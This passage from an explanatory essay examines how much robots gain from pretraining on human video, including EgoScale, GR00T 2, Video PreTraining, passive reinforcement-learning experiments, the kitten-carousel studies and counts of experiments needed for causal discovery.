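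The tracked hands in this footage supply the action labels that ordinary internet video lacks, so it doesn't test learning from such video. Kareer and colleagues themselves contrast their recordings with YouTube videos. The difference is smaller for most of the footage in EgoScale, which comes from real homes, shops and workplaces and has only rough hand positions estimated by standard software. An engineer could run that software on first-person clips from the internet, but it would have much less information about the hands when they are out of view or the video cuts to another shot.

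### How much do robots improve?

Kareer and colleagues chose four tasks in which the human recordings showed something missing from the robot recordings. They collected 14 hours of human video, three to five hours per task.

| Task | New in the human video | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
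| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

(The first two rows give the share of successful attempts. The last two measure how well the robot put objects in the right places.)

For the dresser and the eggs, human video helped nearly as much as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. For clearing the table, the robot's own data was clearly better. For that task, 400 demonstrations from a different model of robot also helped, but like the human video, they helped less than the robot's own data.

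Zheng and colleagues tested finer hand movements: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The robot received 20 demonstrations of the shirt task and 100 of each of the others. The best version went through both rounds of training on human recordings, and its average success rate was 54% higher than that of a version without pretraining. Human video alone also led to better results than the closely matched recordings alone on most tasks.

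They then gave the robot only one demonstration of each new task, along with 100 human demonstrations recorded with the matched equipment. The robot succeeded in 88% of attempts at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles. For the bottle task, it received this set of demonstrations for each of three bottles. Versions that had skipped either earlier round of training failed. Although the tasks were new, the robot's earlier training had included similar movements, such as folding.

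The developers of GR00T 2 used far more data. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, announced the system for NVIDIA in November 2026. It learned from 402,730 hours of head-camera video, 10,184 hours of people using hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robots under remote control. Infobae reports its average success on 50 tasks that the robot hadn't practised:

| Robot demonstrations per task | Average success |
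|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 95% |

Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time. But NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations, so the average in the last row had to be above 80%. Nobody can tell from these selected tasks how often the method fails.

A separate comparison is better evidence that human video helped. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), NVIDIA tested a two-handed robot on 72 tasks after raising the share of human video from 0% to 100% (presumably the share of the available human video used, not its share of all the training data). Success rose from 50% to 70% on the real robot and from 64% to 77% in a video simulation. The robot also succeeded at four laboratory procedures it had learned from head- and wrist-camera footage of people, without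 remote-control demonstrations of those procedures.

Outside researchers have not yet tested NVIDIA's results for GR00T 2, a model the company plans to release in December 2026. They can already test an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April after training it on more than 20,000 hours of human video.

### Does more video keep helping?

Zheng and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, then trained each on the robot tasks without the closely matched recordings. The robot's average score for completing tasks rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most. These scores include partial credit, such as 0.4 for grasping the tongs even if the robot never picks up the fruit.

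The researchers also measured how accurately each model predicted people's hand movements in new video. They fitted the error with this formula, where D is the amount of human video in hours:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The formula can't be right as printed. L is an average squared error, which can't be negative, but the formula gives a negative value above about 3,000 hours. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

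On that reading, every doubling of the video reduces the error by about 0.002. Each extra hour therefore helps less than the one before, although Zheng and colleagues say they saw no evidence of diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours takes ten times as much new footage as going from 1,000 to 2,000 and reduces the error by the same amount. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because the formula would reach zero error at about 3 million hours.

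When the smaller models were trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, their predictions stopped improving or got worse as training continued, because they overfitted to a collection that was too narrow.

Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence varied the robot data instead. They added the same human video to models pretrained on different fractions of the company's robot recordings. The human video didn't help models with no robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, it also didn't help models with half the variety, and may have made them worse. It helped considerably with three quarters or more, and adding recordings from other kinds of robots helped further.

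More varied robot data alone did not teach the robot to sort eggs. Its score levelled off because none of those recordings showed sorting. The model could learn the sorting rule from the human videos, but only if it had also trained on enough robot data.

The two studies seem to differ on how much robot data is necessary. NVIDIA's robot improved with a few hours of matched robot recordings and up to 100 demonstrations per task, while Physical Intelligence's needed a large and varied robot collection before human video helped. The amount of human video may explain this. A model trained on 14 hours of human video may need to have already learned how to relate a human arm to a robot's, whereas one trained on 20,000 hours can learn much more about hands before it is trained on robot data. The robots, cameras and training methods also differed, so this is only a guess.

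A human-like robot hand may also make the transfer easier. Zheng and colleagues tried a second robot, whose hands have three fingers and seven joints. Pretraining on human video raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both of its tasks, but they had added recordings of this robot to the second round of training. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) still lists as open questions how much the gains depend on a human-like hand and whether the method works equally well for hands with very different designs.

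### Learning without tracked hands

Latent actions could let engineers use video without hand tracking, but the codes often capture the background or the body's appearance.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *DreamX* by starting with a video generator that has already learned a good deal about how scenes move. For each short stretch of a clip, the system condenses 1,200 pieces of information into a code of four. A second copy of the generator must then rebuild the clip from its first frame and the codes. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the codes should mainly need to describe the movement.

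The system was trained on human and robot video together and tested on LARYBench, a benchmark for latent actions. The average error in recovering robots' movements from its codes was 0.17, compared with 0.38 for the next best method and 0.97 for LAPA, the system whose codes carried over a robot's appearance in the earlier experiment. The codes also identified the type of action correctly 70% of the time, against 62% for the next best method.

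Part of this advantage may come from the training data. DreamX used recorded actions where they were available, which earlier studies found very helpful. It also trained on recordings from AgiBot, a collection related to one of the benchmark's four sources of robot movements. This overlap can't fully explain its lead, because it also did much better than its rivals on the other three sources. The benchmark measures how much information the codes contain about movements, not whether a robot that uses them completes more tasks.

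Other systems, such as DreamDojo, predict what will happen next in the scene. DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video. VentureBeat quotes its developers' claim that it generalises well to varied objects and environments, but only "after post-training", meaning after it has been adapted to a particular robot.

Models can also learn plans from video. *PhysBrain* (2025) describes software that turns first-person human video into training material about how objects change and what steps a task requires. A model trained on it reportedly needed fewer robot examples afterwards and succeeded more often.

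Plans don't have to come from video, though. NVIDIA paired GR00T 2 with a separate reasoning model that broke tasks into steps and monitored its progress. With both models, robots assembled three toys in 97 or 98 out of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone.

### What does a higher success rate show?

A robot that gets better at using tongs after pretraining on videos of people might have learned to see the tongs more clearly. It might have learned what people usually do next, such as reaching for a piece of fruit after picking up the tongs. Or it might have learned what its own actions cause, such as how hard to squeeze the tongs so the fruit doesn't slip. Only this last kind of learning would help it choose well among actions that people never take in that situation.

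The egg experiment mainly tested whether the robot could learn from video what people do next. The robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons. The videos showed which carton people chose for each colour, and the robot could follow that rule without learning anything new about what happens when it moves an egg.

Kareer and colleagues also tried to separate plans from movements. On the spice rack and dresser tasks, one part of the model writes the next step in words and another carries it out. They trained both parts with human video, or only one of them:

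- When only the planning part learned from people, the movement part misunderstood its instructions. Told to pick up a spice bottle, it went for bottles that were already on the tray.
- When only the movement part learned from people, the planning part gave poor instructions. It went on asking for a bottle long after the robot had picked one up.

Training both parts on human video worked best, so the video helped with more than the plan. But the movement part may have improved at recognising which bottle the instruction meant rather than at moving the arm.

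Zheng and colleagues trained models on the same video but varied what they had to predict from it. Models that predicted only wrist movement did badly on every robot task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Models that predicted fingertip positions did better on some tasks, and those that predicted all the finger joint angles did best overall. Seeing more pictures of hands and objects can't explain these differences, so the finger labels must have helped, either by teaching the movements themselves or by making the model attend to details that matter for grasping.

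This still isn't direct evidence that the robot had learned to predict the effects of its actions. EgoScale trained its model to predict people's hand movements, but not what those movements did to the objects. Someone can predict that a cook will turn a bottle cap to the left without knowing what would happen if she turned it to the right.

GR00T 2 comes closer, because it predicts future video along with the robot's movements. Even so, its results suggest that the robots could make many of the necessary movements but often had difficulty choosing where to act. When another model marked on the image where to grasp an object and where to put it, success at short tasks rose from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another.

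### Tests that could separate the explanations

Some informative comparisons seem to be missing. For example, engineers could repeat the EgoScale training with the hand movements shuffled between clips of the same task, as Yeom and colleagues did with robot actions. The model would see the same pictures, but the labels would no longer match them. If the robot still improved almost as much, most of the original gain would have come from better perception or a general idea of how hands move.

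In both of NVIDIA's comparisons, more human video also meant more video altogether. Replacing the human video with an equal amount of other material, such as photographs or film of animals and traffic, would show how much of any improvement depends on watching people handle things.

Researchers could test whether a scene-prediction model has learned the effects of actions by having it predict the results of actions that people rarely take. People usually lift a plate by its rim, but a robot could push it from one side or press down on its edge. If a model trained on human video predicted the results of these actions better than one trained only on robot data, it would have learned something from the video about causes, beyond people's habits.

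None of this would show whether a robot can cope with a hidden reason for someone's action. Often the reason is something the person can feel. Suppose people carry pots with lids on, and half the pots are full. People feel the weight and use two hands for 90% of the full pots and 10% of the empty ones. Full pots spill 10% of the time with two hands and 40% with one, and empty pots never spill. On film, pots carried with two hands spill more often than pots carried with one (9% against 4%), just as stirred sauces burned more often, even though using two hands makes a spill less likely.

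Researchers could train robots on such footage, with accurate hand tracking, and then have them carry pots without sensing the weight. A robot that copied how often people used one hand or two would spill 12.5% of the pots. A robot that chose whichever method had spilled less in the footage would always use one hand and spill 20%. A robot that knew the effects of its actions would always use two hands and spill 5%.

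## How much acting must be added to watching?

The robot with the pots could correct its mistake about which method spills less by carrying a hundred pots itself, whereas no amount of film of people carrying pots would correct it. If it tosses a coin before each pot to decide whether to use one hand or two, it will use each method about 50 times. One hand spills 20% of pots and two hands spill 5%, so it should have about 10 spills with one hand and 2 or 3 with two. There is about a 99% chance that two hands will have the better record.

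The pots involve only one choice. A learner needs more experiments in a system with many variables that might affect one another, and researchers have worked out how many.

### Counting experiments

In *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) asked how many experiments it takes to find every arrow in a causal graph. Here an experiment means randomising only one variable, in as many trials as necessary, and recording all the others. For more than two variables, N − 1 experiments are always enough, and some graphs require that many.

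A more obvious way to find out whether one gene directly affects another is to hold all the other genes constant and vary the first. With ten genes at three levels each, repeating this for every pair and every combination of the other genes' levels could take 295,245 experiments. Nine are enough because each experiment also provides information about the genes that weren't set. The associations among those genes show which are directly connected, though often not in which direction.

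A researcher who can randomise several variables at once needs even fewer. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a paper first presented in 2005, prove that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are then enough, rounded down if necessary. For eight variables, A to H, that makes four:

| Experiment | Randomise | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
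| 1 | E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | C, D, G, H | A, B, E, F |
| 3 | B, D, F, H | A, C, E, G |
| 4 | Nothing | All eight |

For any two variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one and leaves the other alone. Experiment 3, for example, randomises B but not A. If A and B stay associated whatever else the researcher controls for, B directly affects A. If they don't, either A affects B or neither directly affects the other.

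The fourth experiment is passive observation. It is needed because the first three all randomise H, which hides any effect that other variables have on it. Watching the system run by itself shows which variables are directly connected to H. Without H, the first three experiments would be enough for the other seven variables.

Eight variables take five experiments if the researcher can randomise only two at a time, and seven if only one. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. A thousand variables take 10 experiments with no limit on how many can be randomised at once, and 999 with a limit of one.

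These results assume that the researcher has recorded every common cause, that no arrows form a loop, and that the variables don't affect which cases enter the records. They also assume faithfulness, perfect data, and the ability to set any variable. The kitchen with an unrecorded danger breaks the assumption about common causes, and the clips of icy steps break the one about which cases enter the records. The theorems give the number of experiments, not the number of trials, so four experiments could still mean thousands of evenings.

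Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that a system with hidden common causes would take N experiments that set one variable each, or 2 log₂(N) that set many. For eight variables, that would be eight or six experiments, respectively. One laborious method that does work for eight variables is to run eight experiments, each leaving out a different variable and independently randomising the other seven. No hidden cause can then link the seven randomised variables to the eighth, so any that are associated with it must affect it.

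The learner doesn't have to do these experiments. Someone with records of all four and a note of which variables the researcher set could draw the same graph. But a learner might still need to act for other reasons. Two experiments tested this by giving a passive partner the experience of an active one.

### The kitten in the basket

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that the kittens spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism transferred its movements to the other, which rode in a basket. The two therefore saw much the same things.

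Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals learn to guide their movements by sight only if they move themselves.

In 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether riding had just made the kittens reluctant to move. They let the same kitten walk with one eye open and ride with the other open. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, which a general reluctance to move would not explain. They also found that kittens that had only ridden at first were slower to learn to stretch out their legs towards an approaching surface once they were allowed to walk. Riding may have taught them that nothing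 they did changed what they saw.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the riders had paid less attention. Some of their kittens sat still and watched toy cars race round a track. Others could move their carts by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to distinguish the deep side without walking, while kittens with nothing to hold their attention did not. This counts against Held and Hein's claim that self-produced movement is necessary, though the kittens with carts did control their own motion. Attention might also explain the result with one eye at a time, since a kitten may look less carefully while riding.

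In another interpretation, from *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, the riding kittens may have seen exactly what the walking kittens saw, but had no chance to learn which of their own movements went with which changes in the view. A kitten riding in a basket can't feel the commands that the walking kitten sends to its own legs. In that respect, the rider is like a robot watching video without recorded actions.

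So the carousel tested more than whether watching can identify the effects of actions. The riders lacked the actions themselves, and perhaps the motivation to look. The cliff test also measured whether a kitten used depth to choose where to step, so a kitten might fail it despite having learned a good deal about which events follow which.

### Two networks with the same experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the carousel for neural networks. An active network learned to play Atari games by trial and error. A passive network with the same design, but different random starting values, trained on the same records in the same order. The records included the active network's actions as well as the screens and rewards.

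Each network estimated how much reward each possible action would eventually lead to, and chose the action with the highest estimate. Across 57 games, the passive networks generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of the situations in the records.

The researchers looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time, mostly in four of the games:

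| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| It trains towards targets computed by the active network | Gap slightly smaller |
| The active network takes more random actions | Gap much smaller |
| The game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the last one | Little difference |
| It trains on a larger store of past play | Decline slower, but still substantial |
| It trains more often on the same records | Worse |
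| It trains only its last layer and shares the rest with the active network | Gap gone |
| 10% to 20% of its training data come from its own play | Gap much smaller |
| Half of its training data come from its own play | Gap gone |

The main problem was actions that the active network rarely took. Suppose a skilled player comes to a ledge and walks left 99% of the time, because jumping means losing a life. If a network wrongly gives jumping the highest value, it will be wrong about only 1% of the records from that ledge, but when it plays, it will jump every time it gets there.

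An active network that makes this mistake will jump, lose a life, and add the result to its training data. The passive network's mistakes don't change what it trains on. This explains why adding a little of its own play to its training data helped so much, because that play contained the actions it wrongly preferred. It also explains why random actions by the active network helped, but random behaviour by the game did not.

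In another test, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original and let it keep playing, and trained the copy on recordings of that play. The copy at first played as well as the original, but its play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same happened when the copy only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. It predicted accurately for the recorded play, but its estimates for unusual actions were poor enough to ruin its own play.

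The records probably did identify the effects of the actions, so this is not a pure test of causal identification either. The active network chose its actions based on the screens it saw, with some randomness, and the passive network saw the same screens. No hidden information influenced the choices, and every action had some chance of occurring. A learner that kept a separate value for each action in each situation could in principle have learned the right values, given enough examples of each. The passive network failed because of how neural networks estimate values for situations and actions they have rarely seen.

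The result also doesn't apply to all passive training. An earlier study trained networks successfully on records of all 200 million steps of play, whereas the standard store in these experiments held only the latest million. Lampinen and colleagues' passive network also learned to experiment, but by imitation. An imitator only has to predict what the expert did, so it never has to estimate the value of a jump the expert avoided.

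### Much video and a few recorded actions

Some engineers try to teach a system mostly from video, adding a small amount of data with recorded actions. An influential early example used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools from them. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found about 270,000 hours of video of people playing and kept the about 70,000 hours that were suitable. They also paid people to play while software recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements.

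Baker and colleagues used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse model, which works out a player's actions from the video. The model can look at later frames as well as earlier ones. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player has probably just pressed the key that opens it. The model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy. Predicting what a player will do next is much harder because it depends on the player's plans, and a model trained to do this needed about a hundred times as much labelled data. Baker and colleagues report that even 100 hours of recordings were enough for a fairly accurate inverse model.

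The inverse model then labelled the 70,000 hours, and a second network learned from them by behavioural cloning. It could chop down trees, which takes 60 consecutive attack actions once the player is facing a tree. It also made crafting tables, but only 0.19 per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training on recordings of the paid players building houses, it also made stone tools. It made diamond tools only after reinforcement learning, in which it played the game itself. Making a diamond tool takes proficient people more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

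*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system that uses its action data differently. It first learns from internet video by predicting a compact description of the missing parts of a clip, rather than every pixel. *World Models* (2026), a survey, puts the amount of video at over a million hours. The engineers then trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC on 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID to predict what would follow a given action. *V-JEPA 2* calls these recordings "unlabeled", presumably because nobody marked the tasks or whether the robot succeeded. The recordings must still include the robot's actions, because the model couldn't learn to respond to actions without that data.

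To plan, the robot uses the model to predict the results of possible actions and compares them with a goal somebody has given it. According to *World Models*, this worked on real robot arms that grasped and moved objects in new surroundings, without task-specific training or rewards. People supplied intermediate goals. *V-JEPA 2* notes that the planner depends on what the video-trained representation contains. If that representation leaves out how full a glass is, the planner can't take it into account.

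*Vid2World* (2025) converts a trained video generator into a world model that responds to actions. These generators usually produce all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. *Vid2World* changes the generator to produce frames in order and adds a way for actions to steer what comes next. The paper calls the first change "causalization", but "causal" here refers only to the order of the frames, not to whether the model has identified the effects of its actions. The paper reports that the model predicted what happens next better than earlier methods did and also helped with choosing actions. The generator was fairly small, and training was slow.

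Newer systems use no standard ratio of robot data to video. GR00T 2, described earlier, used far more robot data than V-JEPA 2-AC but less than half as much video.

### What the ratios leave out

Dividing the hours of video by the hours of recorded action gives very different results:

| System | Video without recorded actions | Recorded actions | Hours of video per hour of recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
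| Video PreTraining | 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours | 36 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1,000,000 hours | 62 hours | Over 16,000 |
| GR00T 2 | 402,730 hours (head cameras) | 23,500 hours (robots) | 17 |

The ratios of video to action data don't show that V-JEPA 2's method needs hundreds of times less action data than Video PreTraining. Video PreTraining's ratio in Minecraft would be about 700 if it counted only the 100 hours of action data that were enough to train a fairly accurate inverse model. It would be 138 if it instead included the video that was discarded. Adding irrelevant video raises any system's ratio without reducing the action data it needs.

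The recorded actions also had different purposes. In Minecraft, they taught a model to label other people's play, and the finished agent had to choose keystrokes for long periods. V-JEPA 2-AC used them to learn how a robot arm's movements change the scene, and people supplied the goals. GR00T 2 had to perform a much wider range of tasks. The Minecraft ratio also excludes the hours the agent spent playing during reinforcement learning, without which it made no diamond tools.

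A more useful comparison would fix the task and the required success rate, then measure how much action data a system needs with and without the video. If a robot needs 50 hours of action data with the video and 500 without it, the video has saved 450 hours. Even this wouldn't show whether the video had taught the robot the effects of actions or only how to see.

### What a label can't show

A few labels can be very useful when video already distinguishes the actions. Suppose a learner has watched many people use a remote control and has found three kinds of change: the channel goes up, the volume goes up, or the picture disappears. If each button always produces its own kind of change, one labelled press of each button is enough to show which button produces which change. The learner can then apply the labels to thousands of hours of other footage. This case is favourable to Video PreTraining.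 A small share of labelled data also greatly improved latent actions in the experiments described earlier.

Suppose the remote has a fourth button that nobody presses in the footage. Labelling every press in every video won't reveal what that button does. The learner might guess from the symbol on it, or from what similar buttons do on other remotes, but the guess depends on an assumption about how remotes work. If somebody presses the fourth button and records what happens, they have added an intervention, not just a label.

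Labels also don't remove confounding. Even with a perfect record of every movement of the cook's spoon, stirring would still seem to burn sauces. We would learn more about the effect of stirring from a hundred evenings when whether she stirred was chosen by coin toss than from a million labelled hours of her ordinary cooking.

The amount of acting a learner needs therefore depends on which actions the existing records cover. A robot that spends sixty hours lifting plates by the rim, as people do on film, may learn to translate what people do into its own movements. It might learn more about plates if it spent some of those hours pushing on the edge, lifting from one side or using too little force. Engineers could test this by training two copies of a video model on the same number of hours of robot data, one with only skilled demonstrations and the other with some random movements included.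 They could then compare how well the copies predict the results of actions that neither the robots nor the people on film had tried.
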